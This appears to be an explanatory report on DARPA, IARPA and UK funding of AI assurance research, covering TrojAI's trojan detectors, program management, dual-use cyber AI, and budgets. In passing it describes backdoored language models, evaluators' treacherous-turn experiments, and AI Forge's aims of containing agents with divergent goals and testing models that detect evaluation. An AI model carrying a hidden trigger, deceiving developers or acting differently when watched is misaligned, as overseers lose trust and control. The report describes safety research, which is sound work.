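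Jason Matheny is probably the best-known link between IARPA and people who worry about extreme risks from AI. He had worked at Oxford University, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He joined IARPA as a program manager in 2009, according to C4ISRNET's *IARPA gets new director* (2015), and later ran its Office for Anticipating Surprise. He became IARPA's director on August 3, 2015 (ODNI, 2015).

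Matheny stepped down as IARPA's director before the agency announced TrojAI. Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018) reports that he left at the end of a three-year term and that his deputy, Stacey Dixon, took over in August 2018. IARPA first announced TrojAI that December, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). Since a program takes months to plan, some of the early work may well have happened under him, but IARPA's published history of TrojAI doesn't mention him.

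That history also doesn't name the person who thought of TrojAI. The most likely candidate is Jeff Alstott. IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a list from December 2020, during TrojAI's first year of research, names him as the manager of TrojAI and two other programs. It also explains that managers develop their own concepts and then run the research from start to finish. But Alstott may have taken over someone else's idea, as Bruce Draper did at GARD.

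Both men later influenced policy more directly. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Alstott worked on the National Security Council and in the White House science office, then became founding director of a RAND center that studies competition and risks in technology, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott*, a conference biography.

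Their careers show that people who manage technical research at IARPA can move into jobs with far more authority and bring a working knowledge of what can go wrong with AI models. This doesn't prove that IARPA changed national AI policy.

Individual program managers matter partly because IARPA is small. The 2020 list has only 15 of them, so one with a strong interest in AI security could direct a noticeable share of the agency's research. For the same reason, work on AI security could shrink when that person leaves if the successor prefers another field, such as quantum computing.

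### Where the model works against safety research

TrojAI is the clearest example of a program ending at a bad time. It first tested trojan removal in June 2024, and an October test round exposed its detectors' weakness on subtle trojans in language models. According to SIGNAL Media, the research teams finished in December. Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon," though they expected other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work. IARPA originally planned for TrojAI to last two years and it ran for more than four, so end dates can move, but researchers can't count on an extension.

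Some evidence from medicine suggests that longer, more patient funding produces better science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure and lets people change direction, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new topics. IARPA's yearly options look like the opposite approach. However, the institute picks outstanding people and lets them choose their problems, which would be a poor way to find out whether a particular supplier's model contains a trojan.

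Manager turnover can leave someone running a program they would have designed differently. Draper, for example, inherited GARD's strange numerical targets. At TrojAI, Kristopher Reese had replaced Alstott by February 2024. That change did no visible harm, perhaps because the evaluators at NIST and elsewhere provided continuity.

Numerical targets also encourage teams to build whatever scores well. TrojAI's evaluators found that many detectors coped with different model designs and sources of data. But the detectors were extremely sensitive to details of how the evaluators had trained the models, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the number of passes through the data. Reese and colleagues concluded that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors to each round. A real attacker has no reason to use NIST's settings. Having no targets would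 be worse, though, because nobody would have discovered the problem without a common test.

Program research also tends to use models far smaller than the most advanced ones. Reese and colleagues list language models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all, while leading models already had hundreds of billions. TrojAI's method made this hard to avoid because a fair test needs many models, some clean and some with trojans, and training even one frontier model would have cost more than most research programs. A university with an ordinary grant would face the same obstacle. Only an AI company, or someone working with one, can plant a trojan in a frontier model to test whether it can be detected.

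Slow starts widened the gap between these programs and current AI. TrojAI's first test came 18 months after IARPA announced the program, and BENGAL took even longer to get going. IARPA's *TrojAI* dates the proposers' day to February 26, 2019, the same month OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter language model GPT-2. When the first test opened in June 2020, with models that recognized traffic signs, OpenAI was releasing GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The plan was reasonable when IARPA wrote it, and simple image models were a sensible place to start, but a schedule that would suit jet engine research can miss a whole generation of AI.

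### Conditions on research teams

Most of this research has been open enough for academics to build careers on it. DARPA doesn't restrict publication of fundamental research, and TrojAI's teams published widely. But any program for the military or the intelligence agencies may still keep some work secret. As TrojAI was ending, SIGNAL Media reported that the evaluators' final report might never become public. IARPA published it in January 2026, but a researcher deciding whether to join such a program can't count on that.

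DARPA and IARPA generally allow foreign organizations and individuals to take part in their programs if they comply with US security rules and export controls, which limit the sharing of sensitive technology. One of TrojAI's four lead contractors was Arm Inc., the American subsidiary of a British chip designer. Researchers outside the US could also submit a detector to TrojAI's public leaderboard without a contract. Classified work is much more restrictive, so a program like SABER will probably be harder for foreigners to join than TrojAI was.

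Research teams usually keep ownership of what they produce, while the government gets the right to use it. For example, Carnegie Mellon University holds the copyright to one section of TrojAI's final report, the government has a license under defense contracting rules, and everyone else may reuse the text for noncommercial purposes. Under US law, contractors can also usually keep patents on inventions they make with federal money, as long as the government can use them without paying royalties. For software and data, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development, so a company that brings its own detector to a program has to keep careful records of what it built beforehand.

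These terms suit universities and contractors better than leading AI companies. A company might accept a government license for a new detector but refuse to hand over the weights of its best model for testing. This is another reason programs have relied on smaller models with public weights.

### How outsiders can influence a program

The easiest time to influence a program is before the final call for proposals, when the manager is still looking for information. IARPA published a draft of its plans for TrojAI and took comments and questions until January 4, 2019. Companies responded. A researcher could have pointed out, for instance, that a detector tested only on image models might fail on text. IARPA hasn't published a list of the comments and what it changed, so it's hard to tell how much the comments mattered. Researchers can also give input by answering a formal request for information,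 which doesn't commit them to applying for money.

Proposing a seedling gives researchers more control because they supply the idea themselves. A seedling suits a safety problem that no program covers and that a team could investigate within a year. For example, a researcher might propose testing whether a detector for planted deception also works on deception that arises during ordinary training. But IARPA has not always had an open call for seedlings, and even a successful seedling grows into something larger only if a program manager wants to expand it.

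Joining a test and evaluation team may be the most underrated option. TrojAI's evaluators worked at NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. They decided which kinds of trojan the other teams had to find and had some freedom to investigate their own questions. The experiments on whether an agent would develop a treacherous turn came from the evaluators, although IARPA had set up TrojAI to deal with sabotage. Evaluators can't choose the program's overall goal, but if they add a realistic kind of deception to the test, every research team has to work on it.

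The program manager holds the most powerful position. IARPA invites anyone with a creative idea that could help US intelligence to apply for the job. Those who take it spend several years away from research and must show that their idea serves the intelligence agencies. Someone worried about AI systems deceiving their developers would have to explain why this matters to an intelligence analyst, which shouldn't be too difficult.

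### Britain's two approaches

Britain has tried both the program-manager model and something closer to ordinary grants. In 2022, Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled on DARPA. ARIA gives temporary program directors wide freedom to pick a goal and fund teams to pursue it. One of its early programs, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, the director who designed it, was also lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

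Dalrymple's plan followed the approach in that paper. An AI system would propose a solution and a proof that the solution met a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Separate software would then check the proof. For example, a system that balances an electricity grid might have to prove that the risk of a blackout stays below a stated limit. Many experts doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the world for this to work, so a committee might well have rejected the plan. ARPA-E's directors tended to favor divisive proposals of this kind.

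ARIA has more freedom than IARPA because it has no military or intelligence customers to satisfy. IARPA's TrojAI had to start from a problem that agencies would recognize, which was buying a model that someone had sabotaged. ARIA's Safeguarded AI could start from a theory about how to control much more capable systems. Parliament also barred ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years, though individual programs have no such guarantee.

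The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, funds safety research in a more traditional way. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with about £15 million from government, companies and charities and offered grants of up to £1 million. The institute's researchers described the problems they considered most important, and applicants proposed their own approaches. Because projects could range from mathematical theory to experiments on language models, no single sealed test could have compared them all.

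That breadth is useful while nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed. But each project largely has to show its own success, which is how so many weak defenses against adversarial attacks got through peer review. The institute could reduce this risk by having its own staff try to break the methods that look most promising. AI companies also let it test some of their newest models before release, which TrojAI's evaluators could not do. That access helps the researchers it funds only if the companies agree to extend it to them.

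## Do assurance programs also advance AI capabilities?

Some assurance programs also advance AI capabilities. The clearest case is the AI Cyber Challenge, whose winners now build vulnerability-finding AI at Microsoft, but DARPA intended from the start for that contest to make AI more capable. Programs that study flaws in AI itself seem more likely to affect where people use AI than what it can do.

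A capability by-product is an advance in what AI can do, or in how widely people can deploy it, that results from research meant to make it safer. It can come about in four ways:

- A method for defense also works for attack.
- Assurance removes a reason not to deploy a system.
- Tools and people move on to capability work.
- Safety researchers who take military money start working toward military goals.

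DARPA would not regard all of these as side effects, since its purpose is to give the United States a technological advantage. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA has to consider how the military services could use even its most basic research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes a 2019 DARPA call for technologies that provide "increased lethality." That call was not for assurance research, but assurance research serves the same customers.

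### Finding flaws for defense and attack

An AI system that finds a flaw in a web server can help the server's developers repair it or help a criminal break in. DARPA designed the AI Cyber Challenge to favor repair. *ATLANTIS* notes that the systems in its 2016 forerunner exploited flaws as well as patching them. The newer contest rewarded patches most because, as Carney explained in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), many people were already working on finding flaws and the gap was in fixing them. Teams also didn't have to turn a crash into control of the computer.

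Some of the winners are now automating that further step. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several teammates and runs a group there called Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim says that generating working attacks helps defenders see how serious a flaw is and whether a patch stops it. This is a good reason, because many AI-written patches pass their tests and are still wrong. But software that writes attacks to test patches could also write them for an attacker. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that researchers who build such tools usually want to prepare defenders, and often add that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks, but this second argument will stop holding as the models improve.

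The offense-defense balance is how much each side has to invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies. An attacker needs only one flaw and can easily retry a failed attack, while a defender has to protect everything and keep it running. But an attack usually takes several steps, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that defenders can detect any of them.

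*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend computers in live contests. When defenders also had to keep their services available, their success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers got in. But each contest lasted only 15 minutes, and real attackers can take months.

The best evidence from real software concerns Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, shifted to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on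 the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because firms disclosed more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when firms disclose 1,000 and 0.5% when they disclose 2,800. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

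Glasswing also gave defenders a head start, whereas DARPA required the contest's finalists to release their systems to everyone. So far, those systems have been hard to run, which has limited both attackers and defenders, and the framework that Chin and colleagues built makes them easier for both to use. There is still a strong argument for open release, because many volunteers who maintain important software would never get a place in a program like Glasswing.

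Organizations that are slow to install patches are at the greatest risk. Mosk's data cover when companies issued fixes, but not when customers installed them. Theori, the contest's third-place team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organizations. Some organizations thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

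According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools holds back defenders in critical sectors but not attackers. Better assurance would therefore help defenders more than attackers in this case.

### Assurance as permission to deploy

DARPA started the Assured Autonomy program to get learning systems into use. In 2020, it said that limited trust in these systems was "impeding their broad deployment and adoption" in critical defense roles. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) plan to fund university research on interpretability, robustness and human control of AI through a newer program, AI Forge. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA hypothesizes that this research can "accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies. An NSF official quoted there also expects the research to advance AI capabilities.

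Wider use can cancel out an improvement in safety. Suppose a drone fails dangerously once in 1,000 missions, so commanders allow only 1,000 missions a year and expect one such failure. Researchers then cut the failure rate to one in 10,000, and commanders respond by approving 50,000 missions a year, which raises the expected number of failures to five. But if commanders would have flown 50,000 missions anyway to compete with a rival, the research prevents 45 of the 50 failures expected each year.

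This calculation leaves out the lives that the extra missions might save and any harm done by drones that work as intended. The missions may also change, since operators who come to trust a drone to deliver supplies might later use it to find targets.

People who worry about this route can point to evidence that unreliability has kept AI out of military roles. Widder and colleagues found Defense Department research calls from 2017 and 2018 that cited deep learning's "crippling fragility," and several calls that barred deep learning from proposals. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft, says machine learning was "historically prohibited" in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. If doubts like these keep AI out of weapons, an assurance program that resolves them would allow its use there.

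The same study supports the opposite view, that the military will use AI whether or not anyone makes it safe. From about 2020, the calls increasingly presented military AI as inevitable, while still noting that it lacked guarantees. The department seems to have changed its position before researchers had solved the problem. On this view, if a safety researcher stays away, the military still deploys the system, but with less testing before it reaches soldiers and civilians. Research can also expose a fault serious enough to delay or cancel a system.

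I find the second view more convincing for systems the military has already decided to buy, and the first for roles that still exclude AI. Testing reduces harm only if a bad result can change what happens next, and there is no well-documented case of the Pentagon rejecting a system because of these programs' tools. Assured Autonomy's intended effect on deployment is still mostly unrealized.

DARPA's In the Moment program worries me more in one respect, because it measures success by people's willingness to delegate to an AI, which can rise without the AI getting any better. A proof about a vehicle, by contrast, gives people a reason to trust the vehicle.

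### Air combat autonomy

DARPA also funds military AI capability directly. In 2019, it began the Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) to develop "trusted, scalable, human-level" autonomy for air combat. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. ACE then moved its agents to the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, which made 21 test flights before its first mock dogfights against human pilots in the fall of 2023. DARPA's program manager would not reveal who won, but the aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

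The agents had learned by fighting billions of simulated engagements. The simulations did not stop them from overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team had to add limits before real flights. Breaking Defense reports that engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was preparing to work on combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

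In this case, safety work clearly helped advance a combat system. Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots must trust combat drones before the service bought thousands of them. At the time of the first dogfights, the Air Force expected to field more than 1,000 combat drones within a decade.

But ACE seems to have done most of this safety work itself. James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said it built on efforts such as the F-16's collision avoidance system, which takes control if the pilot is about to hit the ground or another aircraft.

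ACE and Assured Autonomy share problems and methods. A presentation published by IEEE CSS (2022), a society of control engineers, discusses a contestant's dogfighting agents and argues that learning-based flight control needs theoretical guarantees. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studies the hazards of a neural-network flight controller bounded by run-time assurance, which is similar to the monitors in Assured Autonomy. These sources are evidence of a shared approach, but they don't show that ACE used Assured Autonomy's software or results.

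### Where the people and tools went

The AI Cyber Challenge's influence on capability work is much better documented. Kim said the contest had influenced everything the group had done at Microsoft. The group built MDASH, a system in which more than 100 specialized AI agents look for flaws and argue over whether each one is real. It also helped Microsoft's AI team design the training environment for a new cybersecurity model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and supplied data from earlier scans.

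The new model, used with MDASH and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 96% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* reports that the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at nearly half the computing cost. Experience from a public contest therefore helped train a new model and make better use of existing ones.

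The winner of the 2016 contest followed a similar path. Its creators' company, ForAllSecure, won a $45 million contract to supply its software-testing tool, Mayhem, to the Defense Department. An Air Force cyberspace operations squadron was already among the tool's users, according to Army Technology. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security and began developing reinforcement learning environments for companies that build language models. CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reports that all 11 employees joined Bugcrowd, a security company, after the acquisition.

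Contestants also draw on expertise from safety work. In late 2023, Trail of Bits helped the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce measure how dangerous language models could be in the hands of hackers. Trail of Bits (2024) reported that the models matched experts only on tasks that depended mainly on language, such as writing phishing emails. The company later applied what it had learned to its own system for the AI Cyber Challenge.

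These examples come from contests whose goal was to build capable systems. The best-documented legacy of the Explainable AI program is in a safer area, research on how language models store facts. That research could eventually help developers build better models too, but the link is much less direct than in the case of Kim's move to Microsoft.

### What would have happened otherwise

AI would almost certainly have become good at finding software flaws without DARPA, as the finalists' reliance on commercial models suggests. DARPA says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. Eight months later, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, more than four times the contest's prize money. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and Mosk notes that Anthropic had not trained it specifically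 for this. The model solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier.

A small program can still matter if it provides something that companies haven't funded. Team Atlanta spent two years learning how to organize many AI agents and used more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) on a single OpenAI model. Microsoft could have paid for a similar effort, but it got a team that had already made many of the mistakes such an effort involves.

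Tests can also have a large effect on capabilities for their cost, because developers can train a model to improve its score. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* offers anyone the contest's challenges and a system for benchmarking models. Access to military equipment can have a similar effect for its cost, because a software company can buy more computing power but can't fly an experimental AI against an Air Force pilot without the military's cooperation.

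If these programs are too small compared with company spending to affect AI capabilities, they may also be too small to make AI safer. Defenders usually answer that companies neglect the safety problems, so a little money goes further there. DARPA makes this argument for AI Forge, saying that industry leaves many national-security problems alone because they have no immediate commercial use. But if industry neglects these problems, a program's contribution to military capability would also be harder to replace.

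### Taking military money

Most AI professionals don't reject military work on principle. Well before the disputes of 2026, CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Interesting research and the chance to do good were the most attractive reasons to take part, while discomfort with how the military would use the results was a common reason to refuse. People were more willing to take part when the funding was only for basic research or when the uses were humanitarian or defensive.

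Supporters argue that the Pentagon will use AI anyway and that boycotts would leave it with fewer people who understand how AI fails. The military also has a practical reason to care about alignment, because commanders can't rely on a system that might pursue hidden aims. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the program as a crucial step toward using alignment research in government and military systems. By August 2026, 129 institutions were taking part in AI Forge's research forum, though it had not yet listed any active projects.

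Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who has refused military funding since the late 1970s, accepts that some of the research it pays for is virtuous. Kuipers refuses money for that research too, telling Trinity News that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful." Refusing all military funding may leave some harmless or valuable projects undone, but it makes Kuipers's position clear.

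Widder and colleagues argue more broadly that military funding shapes research through "mutual enlistment," in which academics adopt military goals and the military adopts academics' favorite methods. They searched 7,187 Defense Department documents from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. In some funding calls, the department promised support for basic research with no particular application in mind, then asked for relevance to national security. In others, it praised a technology, identified what the researchers call "one small problem," and offered money to solve it. Assurance fits this second pattern well, because the problem is often that nobody can trust the technology yet.

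The study is good evidence of what the military asked for, but it didn't measure how much researchers changed their work in response. Gururaja acknowledges receiving some military funding, though not for this study. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, predicts a similar effect from a computing facility that the University of Michigan plans with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory that also checks BENGAL's results. Rohde expects the facility to draw researchers and students toward questions about nuclear weapons and away from nonmilitary science.

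Recent disputes at AI companies are about supplying models to the military, which is different from accepting a grant to test them. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes drafting 25 pages of possible contract terms and oversight rules and organizing a petition that more than 250 colleagues signed. Neither effort stopped Google's deal with the Pentagon. In Transformer, Turner argues that if people pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons but stay while their employer sells unrestricted AI to the military, they teach others to ignore their next pledge.

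OpenAI's head of robotics also resigned over a Pentagon agreement. The company replied that the agreement allowed responsible uses but ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). Outsiders can't easily check such a promise. During an earlier dispute at Google, the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* warned that a company can't ensure the military won't later use a harmless program to kill.

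Turner's point about credibility also applies to grants. Researchers have more influence over a funder if they can publish an unwelcome result and afford to lose the next contract. That may be hard at a university like Carnegie Mellon, which got 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to 2023 figures that Widder and colleagues cite.

### Judging a proposed program

Someone deciding whether to fund or join an assurance program could ask:

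1. **Who benefits if everyone gets the method?** A tool that checks a patch is less useful to an attacker than one that writes a working attack.
2. **Who gets it first, and can they act on it?** Early access helps defenders only if they can repair their systems in time.
3. **Does the program measure safety or willingness to use AI?** People may trust a system more without having good reason to.
4. **Can a bad result stop a deployment?** The program should name the official who would receive the result and has the power to act on it.
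5. **What would happen without the program?** The answer should cover the safety benefit and the capability by-product separately.
6. **Can researchers publish failures and leave?** Secrecy and dependence on one funder both make it harder to object.

AI Forge does fairly well on the fifth question because its topics include problems that companies may neglect. It is weaker on the fourth because DARPA predicts that the research will speed up adoption, but a good test of an AI system should sometimes lead an agency to reject it.

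## How much do the agencies spend on AI assurance, and how secure is the money?

Neither agency publishes what it spends on AI assurance. DARPA probably spends $60 million to $120 million a year on it, judging by the few program costs that are public. IARPA's budget is secret. DARPA's total budget is growing, but assurance has no guaranteed share of it. IARPA appears to have opened no new assurance program since BENGAL, and in 2025 its parent office announced plans to cut nearly half its staff.

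### DARPA's growing budget

The White House has asked Congress to give DARPA $5.04 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) has the figures, here in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 (actual) | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 4.41 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| Basic research, whole department | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Applied research, whole department | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
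| Operational test and evaluation | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

DARPA research would do better than most military research. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported a cut of about a third in the Pentagon's research spending. The department's tables show spending falling less from 2026 to 2027, by 11% for basic research and 23% for applied research. DARPA's basic research would grow by 8%. The Army would lose all three of its budget lines for AI and machine-learning research, worth $68 million in 2026, though it may have moved the work elsewhere.

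DARPA's increase is less certain than it looks, because Congress would have to raise the agency's regular funding by 17% to provide the full amount requested for 2027. In 2026, $467 million of DARPA's money came from a separate spending law that Congress passed in 2025, and the 2027 request includes no such money.

The proposed cut to operational testing may matter more for assurance than anything in DARPA's own budget. This account pays for the Pentagon office that oversees tests of equipment under realistic conditions, and the request would cut the account by two thirds. The department may be moving the work to other accounts, but if it does less testing, better tools from DARPA won't help much because fewer people will use them.

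### Estimating assurance's share

In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion on new and existing AI programs over several years. Its aims included making AI more robust, secure and explainable, as well as more capable. Spread over five years, the pledge would come to about $400 million a year.

Assurance programs are small by comparison. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program was ending. For Explainable AI, Gunning expected each team to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year, so the program's 11 development teams would have cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year.

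Suppose, then, that a typical program costs $10 million to $20 million a year. In 2026, DARPA had at least six that mainly concern whether people can rely on AI: ANSR, In the Moment, ASIMOV, AIQ, SABER and AI Forge. Together they would cost $60 million to $120 million a year, and their share of AI spending would be:

low estimate = (6 × $10 million) / $400 million = 15%

high estimate = (6 × $20 million) / $400 million = 30%

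The least certain number here is the $400 million for DARPA's AI spending. If that spending has doubled since AI Next, the six programs' share of it is only about 8% to 15%. The programs' total would also fall by a third if In the Moment and ASIMOV were excluded as being more about military ethics than assurance. The six programs come to between 1% and 3% of DARPA's whole budget for 2026, which is a safer figure because that budget is known.

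Budget documents can't show how much the agencies spend on AI assurance, because DARPA's budget lines group programs by broad type of technology. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) covers a line that included much of the agency's computing research. The line had $405 million in 2019, and DARPA planned to raise it to $506 million by 2024, but it had only $353 million in 2025, its final year.

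DARPA regrouped its budget for 2026, which made programs harder to follow. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) describes two new projects, together worth $1.4 billion, that absorbed work from older budget lines. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* reports that DARPA requested $346 million in 2026 for a line that combines AI with electronics, quantum science, materials and cyber technology. DARPA could move half its assurance money to quantum sensors without changing that line's total.

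### What IARPA keeps secret

IARPA's spending, like most intelligence spending, is classified. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts for intelligence work in a classified schedule. It publishes a figure of $568 million for the Director of National Intelligence's management account but gives no separate figure for IARPA.

The government's public accounts of AI research don't provide the missing figures. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for federal AI research in fiscal 2026. IARPA takes part in the group that coordinates this research but doesn't report its AI spending to it.

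The best public clue to IARPA's spending on AI assurance is BENGAL's limit of $4 million per team. With five teams, the program could cost up to $20 million over two years, plus whatever Los Alamos gets for checking the results. That is similar to spending on GARD in its last year, but it does not show the rest of IARPA's budget.

### Other funders of AI safety

The sums below cover different periods and kinds of work, so they show only rough scale:

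| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $60 million to $120 million a year (estimate) | Six assurance programs |
| IARPA | Up to $20 million over two years | BENGAL |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million at launch (about $20 million) | Alignment Project |
| ARIA | £59 million (about $80 million) | Safeguarded AI |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | 2025 call for technical safety research |
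| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits | Project Glasswing |

DARPA is probably one of the largest funders of outside research on whether AI can be trusted, but much of its money goes to drones, triage software and other military systems. The Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's call focus on advanced general-purpose AI. Anthropic's credits help companies find flaws in ordinary software, so they resemble the AI Cyber Challenge more than TrojAI.

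The biggest unknown is what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models. They don't publish comparable totals, and much of the cost is computing, which may serve both safety and capability work. A single team with access to a frontier model could easily use more computing than an entire DARPA program.

All these sums are small compared with what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI itself. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a new item in the 2027 request that is 35 to 70 times the estimate for DARPA's assurance programs. That money is less secure than DARPA's because all of it depends on Congress passing a separate spending law.

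### IARPA under a smaller parent

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that ODNI, IARPA's parent office, would shrink by nearly 50% and cut spending by more than $700 million a year. The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* adds that the office had already lost more than 500 of its roughly 1,850 to 2,000 staff that year, and that President Trump had reportedly discussed closing it. IARPA's share of the cut is not public.

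IARPA survived, but its leadership and emphasis changed. Rick Muller was its director in 2024, and Russell Miller had the job by April 2026. IARPA opened its five AI programs that month and presented them as part of Gabbard's plan to deliver technology faster. All five apply AI to intelligence tasks, and none studies how to make AI trustworthy.

IARPA's other recent calls didn't cover assurance either. Between June 2024 and January 2026, the agency announced work on solar power, wireless signals and anonymizing recorded speech. Anonymizing speech protects privacy but doesn't make an AI model more reliable. TrojAI's teams finished in the same period, and the only clear successor is BENGAL, which IARPA had planned years earlier.

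IARPA's Solutions Marketplace could revive some of the work in another form. Companies can submit products until July 31, 2027, and agencies can choose from those that have passed a review, without starting a new competition. In September, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) named cyber and AI security as a special focus, which appears to include detecting poisoned data.

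This would suit a company that had turned TrojAI's research into a product. It would not replace TrojAI, because a company needs a nearly finished product to sell, and detectors for subtle trojans in language models didn't work well enough when the program ended. Buyers would also need an independent test, because a review based on the seller's own results could easily miss a detector's failures on unfamiliar models.

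### The Senate's intelligence bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Tom Cotton, sent its fiscal 2027 authorization bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026, and the Senate placed it on its calendar. At that stage, the bill still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Even if enacted, it would only authorize spending, and Congress normally provides the money through separate laws.

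Two of the bill's 11 sections on AI are about research. Section 707 covers the use of AI in relation to "inadvertent escalation", meaning a conflict that grows without anyone intending it. Section 708 covers how hostile AI systems interact with those of the intelligence agencies. This topic is close to the subjects of GARD and TrojAI, since a hostile system might probe an agency's model for weaknesses or feed it false information.

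Other sections would add to the duties of the government's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, review how the government handles security flaws in AI, require clear labels on AI output used to choose targets, and ban certain models from intelligence systems. IARPA does not appear in any section title, so the research could go to another agency. The bill would also close ODNI's Intelligence Community Innovation Unit within 90 days of becoming law. Congress is therefore interested in AI security, but this bill is weak evidence that it wants IARPA to do the research.

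IARPA's parent office may at least have more influence. On October 5, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, would also take charge of AI policy at the White House. An official with both jobs could press for better testing of the AI that spy agencies use. But the White House role covers broad technology and economic policy, and it comes with no announced increase in IARPA's research.

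### DARPA's newest AI programs

DARPA's recent programs include much more assurance work. SABER, which opened in 2025, attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. AI Forge, the largest new effort by number of participants, opened in June 2026 to study interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The White House asked for the program in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, so it has stronger political support than most research programs.

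Several of AI Forge's topics come from AI safety research. In its report on the program's first 15 research challenges, DARPA asks for ways to contain an agent whose goals may differ from its operator's, and for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. DARPA also accepts that nobody can guarantee clean training data for a model that learns from the whole internet, so it wants researchers to limit the damage from poisoned data, as TrojAI's evaluators recommended.

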